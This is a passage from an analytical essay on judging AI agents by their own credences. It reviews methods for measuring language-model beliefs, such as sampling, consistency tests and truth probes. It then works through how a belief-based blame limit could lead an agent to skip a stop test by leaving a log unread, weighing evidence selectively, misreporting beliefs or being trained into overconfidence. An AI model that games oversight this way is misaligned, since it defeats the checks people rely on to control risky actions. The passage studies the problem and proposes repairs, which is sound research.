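Work on forgetting is closer to the disputed case. Levy and Talbert suspect that people blame someone like Alessandra because they see the bad result and wrongly infer that she did not care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites contrary evidence from Murray and colleagues (2019). In their study, judgments of responsibility depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much concern she had shown. The capacity view would predict this, at least for human beings who forget.

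In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people what an AI could have foreseen. In their first experiment, 50 participants read about a case in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, they gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and 68 for foreseeability, compared with 45 and 38 for the user. These differences were moderately large, at 0.66 and 0.69 standard deviations.

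In a second experiment, with about 160 participants in three groups, one group read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts. Blame fell to 47 for the AI and rose to 87 for the user. Foreseeability ratings also fell for the AI, to 52, and rose for the user, to 81, even though the AI still broke into the accounts. Carro and Lagnado did not vary whether the AI knew of the risk, so their results do not show that foresight causes blame. Participants may have decided who was in control and then assumed that this agent must have foreseen the harm. A designer who used such surveys to estimate what a reasonable agent would foresee might instead measure opinions about who was in charge.

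## Can an AI's actual credences be measured?

The subjective standard requires a number for what the AI believes. In the helper example we stipulated that the software agent had a credence of 0.02, but a designer would have to measure it. Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. First, researchers who say that a language model is 75% confident of something usually mean it literally. Second, it is plausible that language models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Third, even if models do have credences, current methods may fail to track them, in which case most of what researchers say about particular credences could be false.

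The first claim rests on researchers' stated goals. Many want models to report their own confidence honestly, and they worry that a model might merely imitate a well-calibrated person, someone whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time. That worry makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own to report.

The second claim depends on what a credence is. On the mentalist view, it is a real state that, together with what the agent wants, causes the agent to act. On the behaviourist view, it is part of a description of the agent's choices. If the choices are consistent enough, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility with certain credences, whatever is going on inside it. Keeling and Street think researchers have the mentalist view in mind. The most promising argument that models have such states is that the states would explain abilities such as navigating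 a simulated environment and then describing it. But a model might do this by exploiting statistical patterns in language.

A designer who only wants to restrain an agent could settle for a behaviourist credence, since it would at least predict the agent's choices. The philosophers who excuse honest ignorance need more than that, because they care about what the agent was aware of.

### Asking the model

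The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. But language models pick each word at random, favoring likelier words, so the same question can produce 2% on one occasion and 7% on the next. Keeling and Street therefore consider asking the same question many times. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 independent trials, one might infer a credence of about 0.95.

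The difficulty is that the user's settings affect these frequencies. A model gives every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, a score x. It then turns the scores into probabilities with

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting the user chooses. Low temperatures exaggerate the differences between tokens. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and "yes" has a probability of 0.07 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to two-thirds reduces that to 0.02, although nothing in the model has changed.

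Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, typically 1. That removes the distortion, but they still know of no mechanism that would make a model's answers vary in proportion to its credence. A person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film does not name someone else 30% of the time.

One can also read the probability of the token "Yes" directly, without sampling. But "sure" and "absolutely" would affirm the claim too, so it helps to add up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens. Dividing that sum by the total for affirmations and denials removes the effect of irrelevant words. This still leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Rewording the question can change all these figures.

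These objections show that no single output is the same thing as a credence. An output could still measure one well, and experiments can test whether it does.

### Testing stated beliefs against decisions

If a stated probability reflects what a model believes, it should fit what the model does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into two conditions that researchers can check from a model's answers alone.

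The first condition, sufficiency, is that the stated belief should contain everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decisions. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.30 for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the disease in 50 of them and clears the other 50. If 20 patients in the first group and 10 in the second turn out to be ill, the decisions contain information that the stated belief left out. Formally, the action should be statistically independent of the patient's true condition, given the stated belief.

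The second condition is that beliefs guide actions. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should move towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. To test this with more than two actions, Yamin and colleagues give each action a number d, its value if the patient is ill minus its value if the patient is healthy. The average of d, weighted by how often the model picks each action, must never fall as the stated probability rises. The experimenter doesn't need to know the model's values, because a computer can search for any set of values that satisfies the condition.

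Both conditions follow from a description of a near-rational agent. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A near-rational one chooses the probabilities q with which it takes each action so as to maximise

Σ_a q_a × (expected utility of a) − C(q)

where the expected utility comes from the agent's own credences and C is a penalty that lets it stray from the best action. With one choice of C, the agent sometimes picks inferior actions, and does so more often when they are nearly as good. With another, it is reluctant to depart from a default policy. The utility may depend on the action and the true state but not directly on the evidence. Without that restriction, one could explain any behaviour at all as a taste for doing that particular thing on that particular evidence.

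Yamin and colleagues prove that every such agent satisfies both conditions relative to its own credences. So if a model's stated beliefs fail the sufficiency condition, no near-rational agent holding those beliefs would behave as the model does, whatever its preferences. They also prove that if the stated beliefs meet both conditions, some agent of nearly the same kind actually holds them and would produce identical data. Sufficiency alone is not enough, because an agent that stated random probabilities and acted at random would satisfy it.

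Even a perfect pass would not prove that the model believes what it states. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

The tests covered three models from 2025, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The four tasks were diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, conditions behind fever in children, and conditions behind crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times. The model stated a probability in one conversation and made its decision in another, so that the first answer could not influence the second. It could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

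Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to predict the patient's true condition, first from the stated belief alone and then from the belief and the decision together. The table gives the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared error.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
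|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18 | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| Crying | 6 | 7 | −3 | 11 |
| Fever | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Many of the small figures are compatible with zero. Decisions revealed much more than stated beliefs did in the heart task and, for Llama, in the diabetes task. The gap was modest elsewhere. The second condition held clearly in 9 of the 16 combinations and failed outright in one (Llama on fever). In the other six, the data fitted a weaker version of it.

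Sufficiency can fail even when a model is not withholding information. If its stated probability is its belief plus random noise, its decision is a second measurement of the same belief and so adds information. It may therefore be better to treat every answer as an imperfect measurement and combine several.

### Fitting one belief to many answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) assumes that a model has a single hidden degree of belief, z, about each case, and that z influences all its answers. If so, a value of z inferred from some of the answers should predict the rest.

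They put 16 questions to nine models about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. Three of the questions asked for a probability in some form, and 13 asked for a decision. For the decisions, Smolin and Wilder assume that

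log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z), with β > 0

so that the model becomes likelier to act as z rises. The value of z at which it is equally likely to act or not is its effective decision threshold. The model's numerical answers set the scale, because on average they are assumed to equal z.

For capable models, this simple description works well. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. The predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get half. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Asking a strong model for a probability therefore seems a reasonable way to learn what drives its decisions, at least in one-off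 problems like these.

A fixed limit on expected blame requires probabilities that are on the right scale, though, as well as in the right order. A model that halved every probability it stated would still rank the cases perfectly. Better evidence about scale comes from prompts that pose the same choice in three ways. One told the model to act above a given probability, one gave the penalty for each kind of error, and one offered a bet. A bet that wins 19 points if the event happens and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking above a probability of 5%, and the other prompts used matching numbers. The thresholds ran from 5% to 33%, and the lowest is close to the credence of 0.06 at which the verdict on the helper changes.

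Weaker models acted at different values of z depending on the framing, and often required a higher probability before betting. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose thresholds were closer to the ones in the instructions. When a model misses the threshold, we cannot tell from the data whether it stated the wrong probability or applied the wrong rule.

Smolin and Wilder also ask what exactly has the belief. Many models write out reasoning before they answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases. After each piece, they asked the model repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

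Two copies of the software agent, with the same release notes in context, could therefore reach credences of 0.02 and 0.07 by reasoning differently. Both might report their credences accurately, yet the subjective standard would require only one to run the stop test. A designer who uses that standard has to ask the copy that is about to act for its credence after it has finished reasoning.

### Accurate beliefs and good decisions

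A model's stated belief can also be wrong about the world, and this is easier to study in problems where the correct probability is known. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compare the action a model takes with two others: the best action given the evidence, and the action that the model's stated belief would justify. The extra expected cost of the model's action, compared with the best one, then splits into two parts:

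total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the extra loss from acting on the stated belief instead of the correct probability. The residual comes from taking an action other than the one the stated belief justifies.

For instance, suppose the correct probability of a fault is 0.30 and the model states 0.10. A missed fault costs 8 and a false alarm costs 2. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and staying silent has an expected cost of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. A belief of 0.10 would justify staying silent, so the belief loss is 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0. If the model raises the alarm anyway, its total regret is zero and its residual is −1.0. A negative residual may mean that the model acted on a better belief than the one it stated.

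In the test problems, models had to estimate a probability from a table of past observations. With at most one relevant feature in the table, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors of either kind when they could reason first. With three or five features, they made errors, mostly in their beliefs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often took actions that its stated beliefs did not justify, even in the simplest problems. Even when Sun and colleagues gave it the probabilities, it chose the right action only 87% to 90% of the time.

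They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with different rewards. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the model's stated probabilities, but improved its decisions much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the stated probabilities almost as inaccurate as before, perhaps because the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. So an agent trained to launch helpers carefully might state quite misleading probabilities about those helpers. Training on a mixture of belief problems and decision problems improved both the stated probabilities and the decisions.

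A designer could ensure that the stated probability guides the launch decision by feeding it directly into the blameworthiness formula. That probability could still differ from the one that would otherwise have guided the agent, and Sun and colleagues do not assume that a model's report is its true belief.

### Training a probe

Researchers can look at a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token, instead of asking the model what it believes. A probe uses these numbers to predict some property of the text.

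To train one, researchers take a set of statements labelled true or false, run each through the model, and record the activations h at one layer, usually at the last token. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, use the common linear version, with the model's own correct and incorrect answers in place of true and false statements. It finds the weights θ and constant b that minimise

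(1/N) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(θ·h_i + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where y_i is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The first term penalises wrong or hesitant classifications, and the second keeps the weights small. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, often called a truth direction, and a new statement's score depends on how far along it the activations lie.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about what is true, but that information alone does not amount to a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also succeed on a model whose desires happened to correlate with the truth. Yamin and colleagues add that the labels used to train the probe bring in information from outside the model.

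To count as reading a belief, a probe would have to find something the model had learned and work on topics and sentence forms that were not in the probe's training data. It should track what the model represents as true, even when this differs from properties that usually accompany truth, such as being likely to be written. The state it reads should also influence what the model does. To measure a credence, the probe's score would also have to be a degree of confidence.

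There is good evidence that models learn something about truth. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, and all of them separated true from false statements about animals perfectly. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There is also some evidence that what models learn about truth influences their answers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues in which pushing a model's activations along a truth direction made its answers more truthful.

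### Does one truth direction work everywhere?

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. In Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the version of that model trained to follow instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that earlier failures came from the models, not the probes.

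Azizian and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained probes on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, to predict whether a small model had answered correctly. Probes for different tasks mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They transferred well between similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions, but often badly between less similar ones. A probe trained on six of the tasks together did not work well on the seventh.

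Azizian and colleagues call directions with a similarity below 0.5 nearly orthogonal, which uses the term loosely, since 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. But the loss of performance is real. The two papers also disagree less than they appear to. Bao and colleagues count any result better than guessing as a success, while Azizian and colleagues compare each probe with one trained on the task itself. A probe can easily pass the first test and fail the second. The tasks also differ, and representing whether a short factual statement is true may be simpler than representing whether one's own solution to a maths problem is right.

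Neither set of tasks contains anything like a claim about whether a program will obey a stop command. A designer would probably need to train a probe for the software agent on claims of that kind, rather than rely on one trained on animals or trivia.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

An ordinary truth probe classifies every statement as true or false, but a model may have no real support for either a statement or its negation. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models on statements about invented things, such as the claim that the city of Staakess is in Marbate. Common probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with a third category for "neither", and they found a signal for it in the activations that was distinct from those for true and false.

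They also question whether the labels match what a model has learned. Researchers label a statement about Bissau by looking at a map, but the model may never have come across the city. The probe then learns to reproduce the researchers' knowledge instead of the model's.

Their point about scores matters most for measuring a credence. Many probes calculate how far a statement lies from the boundary between true and false, and rescaling that distance to the range from 0 to 1 does not make it a probability. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe failed to detect what the model believes.

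The usual remedy is to adjust the probe's scores until, for example, 7% of the statements that score 0.07 are true. The scores then match how often the statements are true, but they may not match the model's credences. Suppose an overconfident model has a credence of 0.02 in each of a group of statements, 7% of which are true. A perfectly calibrated probe could score each of them 0.07 rather than 0.02.

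In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used the three-category probe to check whether a model's apparent beliefs fit together. In 12 models, they estimated the probabilities of pairs of statements, P and x, and of conditionals of the form "Given x, P". They then checked whether a single probability distribution could have produced all the estimates for a pair. At most 0.21% of pairs met this condition exactly. But the corrections needed were fairly small, typically 1.5 percentage points for statements about cities, 5.2 for the medical uses of drugs and 6.2 for definitions of words.

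If a model's real credences are coherent in this sense, the probe's error is at least as large as these corrections, because the nearest coherent set of probabilities is at least as close to the probe's estimates as the real credences are. If the real credences are not coherent, we can learn little about the error from the corrections. Dies and colleagues describe the probe's output as an estimate of how strongly the model supports a statement, not as a direct observation of a credence.

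Dies and colleagues mainly set out to measure how stable a model's beliefs are. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes the second belief more fragile. To measure stability, they take each other statement the model doesn't reject and check whether the belief stays above a threshold when the model takes that statement as given. The belief's stability is the share of these statements for which it does. Average stability was typically about 0.88 for cities and just over 0.7 in the other two domains. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

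They then matched beliefs of equal probability and had a simulated user challenge the model about them three times. On average, the less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, but the effect was clearly different from zero in only 11 of those. Stability is therefore at best a weak guide to how a belief will hold up. Still, a designer who measures the agent's credence at the start of a long task can't assume it will be the same when the agent launches the helper.

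### Role-play

Instructions often assign an AI agent a role. An agent told to act as a confident engineer might state a credence of 0.02 because such an engineer would, and it isn't obvious whether that is the agent's own credence.

Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and applied truth probes to falsehoods that those figures would have accepted. They put the scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training the model on 300 answers in character made it play the part convincingly but raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05. A method that trained the model more deeply in each figure's outlook raised them by 0.124. The largest change, 0.28, came in a model with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model behave badly across many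 subjects. The falsehoods in that case were mainly about historical atrocities.

The model's behaviour followed a similar pattern. When challenged, it defended a falsehood 14% of the time after the first kind of training, 62% after the deeper training and 56% with emergent misalignment. Ordinary role-play thus seems to change what a model says much more than what it represents as true, while some kinds of training change both. Sturgeon and colleagues admit that their probes may be tracking something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

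von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give this worry some substance. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them in the ordinary assistant role and half as characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Unlike Sturgeon and colleagues, who placed the false statements in the user's message, they used falsehoods that the models had produced themselves. Many of eight earlier probes failed to pick these out, especially when the true and the false answer both appeared under the same character's instructions.

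To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that normally goes along with it. In one, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer, 11, in square ones. A probe that rates the wrong answer higher is detecting obedience to instructions rather than truth. Another test set truth against how likely an answer was, and the third set it against what the character privately believed. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new probe, trained partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three, so the problem may lie more in the training data than in the method.

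Von Klinski and colleagues define the model's default belief as whatever it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, and a designer might well choose it too. But if playing a character changes how the agent acts, the credence that led to the launch may be the character's rather than the default one. The subjective standard does not specify which of the two to use.

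### From a true statement to a risk of harm

Suppose a probe passed all these tests for statements of fact. It would still not supply the credence that expected blame needs.

The first difficulty is that truth probes are trained on statements whose truth is settled. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true and 800 false statements. Such examples teach a probe to separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain", but not to distinguish a credence of 0.02 from one of 0.07, since a claim with either credence would be grouped with the false statements. A claim about what a helper will do next week may also fall into Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's third category, where the model has little support for either answer.

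The blameworthiness formula also compares what would happen if the agent launched the helper untested with what would happen if the agent tested it first. These are claims about an action's effects, which a conditional such as "Given x, P" may not capture. Suppose agents usually skip the stop test only for very simple helpers. An untested launch would then be evidence that the helper was simple and safe. A model could reasonably give a low probability to failure given an untested launch, but a higher probability to the claim that launching this particular helper untested would lead to failure.

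A causal model partly avoids this problem. In the helper example, the expected blame of the untested launch equals the probability that the helper has a fault the test would catch. Whether the helper has such a fault is a question about its present state, much like whether a patient has kidney disease, and a designer could ask the agent about it in the ways that Smolin and Wilder tried. However, the designer would have to supply the causal model, and the answer would represent the agent's view of the risk only if the agent understood the situation as the model describes it.

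### How much error would change the verdict?

Suppose the agent's true credence that an untested helper would ignore a stop command is 0.07, but the measurement gives 0.02. A test would still leave a risk of 0.01, so the expected blame for skipping it is 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06, which is over the limit of 0.05. Using the measured credence, the agent calculates only 0.01 and skips the test.

The error here is five percentage points, but any reading below 0.06 would have the same effect, so an error of slightly more than one point is enough. To make their probe's estimates coherent, Dies and colleagues typically had to correct them by more than that in all three domains.

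Common ways of scoring and training models barely penalize errors of this size. Sun and colleagues rewarded accurate beliefs with 1 minus the squared error, so stating 0.02 when the right answer is 0.07 earns 0.9975 out of a possible 1. Repeated sampling doesn't help much unless there are many trials. Even if an agent with a credence of 0.07 answered "yes" with exactly that probability, there would be a 23% chance of getting no "yes" in 20 trials.

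An error in the other direction does less harm. If the true credence is 0.02 and the measurement gives 0.07, the agent runs a stop test it didn't need. A designer might therefore add a safety margin by assuming that the true credence could be five points higher than the reading. The agent could then launch the helper untested only if its measured credence was below 0.01, which is the risk that remains after a test. It would have to test every helper except those it considered safer untested than tested.

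## What does an AI gain by not knowing, if it is judged by its own beliefs?

Even if a designer could measure the software agent's credences perfectly, the subjective standard would still have a weakness, because the agent can influence what it comes to believe. If the agent is allowed to launch the helper untested only while its credence in a fault is low, it may do better by avoiding evidence that could raise that credence.

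Suppose the agent finds an unread log of the helper's earlier runs. The agent's credence that an untested helper would ignore a stop command is 0.02. It thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the log shows past trouble, which would raise its credence to 0.20. Otherwise its credence would fall to 0. Its expected credence after reading the log is therefore 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, the same as its current credence, as it must be for an agent that updates consistently.

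An untested launch is worth 10 to the agent, and a tested one is worth 9 because the test takes time. The agent itself gives no weight to the harm that an unstoppable helper could do, so only the limit on expected blame can make it run the test. If the stop test catches half of all faults, and we ignore the small reduction for cost in the blameworthiness formula, the expected blame of skipping the test is half the agent's credence that there is a fault. That is 0.01 before the agent reads the log, 0.10 after a bad log and 0 after a clean one. The limit is 0.05.

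If the agent leaves the log unread, it launches untested and gets 10. If it reads the log, it launches untested nine times in ten, and the limit forces a test the other time:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9

The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.1 to keep the log closed, although by its own estimate this doubles the chance that the helper ignores a stop command. That chance is 0.02 if the log stays closed, and 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 if the agent reads the log and tests after bad news.

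### Why free information normally cannot hurt

This result is odd because an agent with no such limit never has a reason to refuse free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, but the idea is older. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

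The proof is short. Let K_i be the possible states of the world, e_k the possible results of looking, and A_j the available acts. An agent that chooses now gets an expected utility of

max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(K_i) P(e_k | K_i) U(A_j, K_i)

and an agent that looks first gets

Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(K_i) P(e_k | K_i) U(A_j, K_i)

The two expressions differ only in the order of the maximum and the first sum. The first agent picks one act for all results, while the second picks an act for each result. The second agent cannot do worse, because it can pick the same act every time. It does strictly better if some result with a positive probability would change which act is best.

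Skyrms identifies the assumptions behind the proof. Looking must not change the state of the world, and the same acts must be available afterwards. His example of how this can fail is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The agent must also expect to update its beliefs properly and then choose the best act.

A limit on expected blame violates the assumption about acts. The agent can launch the helper untested before it reads the log, but not after it has read a bad one. It could not regain that option by ignoring what it read, because the limit applies to its current credence. Without the limit, this agent would launch the helper untested whatever the log showed, so reading the log would have zero value.

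Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, study the same problem in the regulation of buildings and other structures. A manager must repair a structure if its probability of failure exceeds a threshold. If she thinks the rule is too strict, she may pay to avoid a free inspection. They contrast this rule with one that depends on the actual state of the structure, such as a ban on opening a damaged building. That ban can be treated as an enormous loss from opening the building when it is damaged, so Good's theorem still applies. This isn't possible when the ban depends on what the manager believes.

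Researchers in mathematical optimisation encountered the problem much earlier. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gave an example with a chance constraint, a requirement that some condition hold with at least a given probability. In that example, information had negative value, and perfect information was worse than a sample. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) cites Peter Wakker's more general result that people who do not maximise expected utility can be averse to information.

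### When the agent wants too much information

A limit can also make nearly irrelevant evidence valuable. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.101, which puts its expected blame just over 0.05 and obliges it to test. Some available evidence would move the credence to 0.098 or 0.104 with equal probability. This gives the agent an even chance of avoiding the test, so its expected payoff rises from 9 to 9.5. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 in expected payoff for evidence that barely changes its belief about the helper. Pozzi and colleagues call this overvaluation, and they show that the value of nearly irrelevant data can be arbitrarily large under such a rule.

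An agent that can choose when to stop looking has a further advantage. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.20 and receives evidence in many small pieces that would eventually settle the matter. If it stops as soon as its credence drops just below 0.10, its credence must end up either just below 0.10 or at 1. The probability-weighted average of these two outcomes must be 0.20, so the probability that it stops just below 0.10 is about 0.8/0.9, or 0.89.

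The agent could update honestly at every step and would never break the limit. But with this way of gathering evidence, the chance of a helper that ignores a stop command is about 0.14, compared with 0.10 if the agent had run the stop test at the start.

### Replacing the limit with a charge

Pozzi and colleagues recommend penalties and incentives in place of belief-based bans. A penalty can depend on actual failures or be proportional to the probability of failure. A designer could keep the agent's own credences and subtract 20 times its expected blame from the value of each action. For the original log, the results are:

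| Rule | Log unread | Log read | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.05 on expected blame | 10 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Charge of 20 × expected blame | 9.8 | 9.9 | +0.1 |

Under the charge, the agent still tests when its credence is above 0.10, as it does under the limit, but it now wants to read the log. If the log is clean, the agent avoids the charge for launching untested, and if the log is bad, the agent learns that the test is worth running. The charge rises smoothly with the agent's credence, so the agent does not risk suddenly losing an option by reading the log.

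This repair is an improvement, and it shows that an agent judged by its own credences need not avoid evidence. The incentive in the example comes from combining those credences with a fixed limit. But the repair depends on honest updating. An agent that could persuade itself to lower its credence from 0.02 to 0 would avoid the whole charge of 0.2, whatever the log contained.

### How an AI could come to hold a convenient belief

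Leaving the log unread is the simplest method, but it requires an agent that looks ahead, understands how the limit will affect it and values the untested launch enough to skip the log. An agent that opens every file out of habit would not do it. The studies by Yamin and colleagues, Smolin and Wilder, and Sun and colleagues gave their models the evidence directly, so they don't show whether a model would decline to look. The prediction that it would comes from the calculation above. A researcher could test this by giving an agent an optional log, with and without a limit on its expected blame, and comparing how often it opens the log.

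An agent could also read everything and weigh it selectively. People do this when they examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. A language model could do it by reasoning about the log several times and keeping the answer that suits it. Suppose each attempt independently has a one-in-three chance of putting the agent's credence low enough to skip the test. If the agent makes up to five attempts and stops when it gets such a credence, it can skip the test with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 0.87. Smolin and Wilder's 2026 finding that a model's probability varies with its reasoning suggests this is possible in principle. But they did not give their models a reason to prefer one answer, so they did not test for selective weighing.

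Training could produce convenient beliefs without the agent choosing them. Suppose developers reward the agent for finishing jobs quickly but let it launch a helper only if its own expected blame stays within a limit. If the helpers' real risk of failure is 0.20, a version of the agent that believes the risk is 0.20 has to test them and earns 9. A version that believes it is 0.09 can launch them untested and earns 10. If each failure reduces the reward by h, the two versions earn 9 − 0.10h and 10 − 0.20h on average, so training will favour the overconfident version whenever h is below 10.

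The evidence for this last possibility is partial. Sun and colleagues (2026) found evidence that rewarding good decisions does not automatically keep stated beliefs accurate, and Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found evidence that training can alter beliefs. Neither study rewarded a model for acting under a blame limit, so neither shows that such training would push the model's credences in the convenient direction.

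A false belief produced in this way might be hard to catch. Haralambiev (2026) reports in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that deception probes largely miss a model that believes its harmful conduct is right.

A penalty for actual failures would help with selective weighing and with training, because believing that a helper is safe does not reduce the penalty. But such a penalty depends partly on luck, and failures may be too rare in training to teach the agent much. Using this penalty also means no longer judging an action before anyone knows how it turned out.

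### Wilful blindness

The law creates similar incentives. Pozzi and colleagues point out that it usually punishes recklessness (knowingly exposing others to a risk) more heavily than negligence (failing to take the care a prudent person would). Someone who suspects bad news may therefore prefer not to hear it.

The doctrine of wilful blindness removes some of this advantage by treating some people who avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted a defendant's suspicion and deliberate avoidance as a substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the United States Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

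The software agent satisfies the second part if it keeps the log closed to escape the limit. It does not satisfy the first, because it gives a bad log a probability of 0.1 and a faulty helper a probability of 0.02, and neither is high. At the same probabilities, it could leave each new helper's log closed without being wilfully blind about any one of them. The conclusion is less clear when many helpers are considered together. If the logs are independent, an agent that leaves 22 of them unread should be about 90% sure that at least one shows trouble. A court could reasonably say that the agent believed this to be highly probable.

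The first part of the test also relies on the defendant's own beliefs. An agent would escape it by weighing the evidence selectively until it no longer suspected anything, or if training had made it overconfident. Wilful blindness therefore covers only flagrant avoidance, while ordinary carelessness falls under the law of negligence.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure what organisations that rely on AI know, or could easily find out. He gives each available procedure for checking a fact a score:

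score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + cost / reference cost)

A procedure may take time or computation. Its error rate combines the chances that the system retrieves the wrong material, misstates it or verifies it wrongly. The organisation's knowledge of a fact is the score of its best available procedure, whether or not anyone has used that procedure.

Suppose the agent can read the log in one second, the reference time is 60 seconds, and the log is wrong 2% of the time. The score is then 0.98 / (1 + 1/60), or about 0.96.

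Perrier then connects the scores to legal categories. An organisation has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently reliable check. It has constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats it as knowing, if a good enough check was available and the organisation should have run it. A score close to 1 is evidence of wilful blindness if the organisation deliberately chose not to run the check. In one of his examples, a regulator warns a financial firm that certain transactions suggest attempts to evade sanctions. A compliance officer could search for them in seconds, but a senior manager tells the team not to run any new searches before the next audit.

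This could work well for AI agents, since their records may show that an agent found a log and chose not to open it. However, the score measures only how easily someone could have found out, not suspicion, which the court's test requires. The score also depends heavily on the reference time. Cutting it from 60 seconds to one lowers the score for the same log to 0.49. Someone has to decide how little effort an organisation can make to find out before its ignorance counts against it.

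Perrier's demonstration, which he presents as a toy simulation, compares two imaginary firms searching 62 invented documents. It shows how to calculate the scores but provides no evidence that courts would agree with them.

### Can a subjective standard require inquiry?

A defender of the subjective standard can reply that leaving the log closed is itself an action the agent should answer for. On the agent's own credences, the probability of the bad outcome is 0.02 if it launches without reading the log or testing, and 0.01 if it reads the log and tests after bad news. The blameworthiness formula therefore assigns the choice not to read the log a degree of 0.01, well below the limit.

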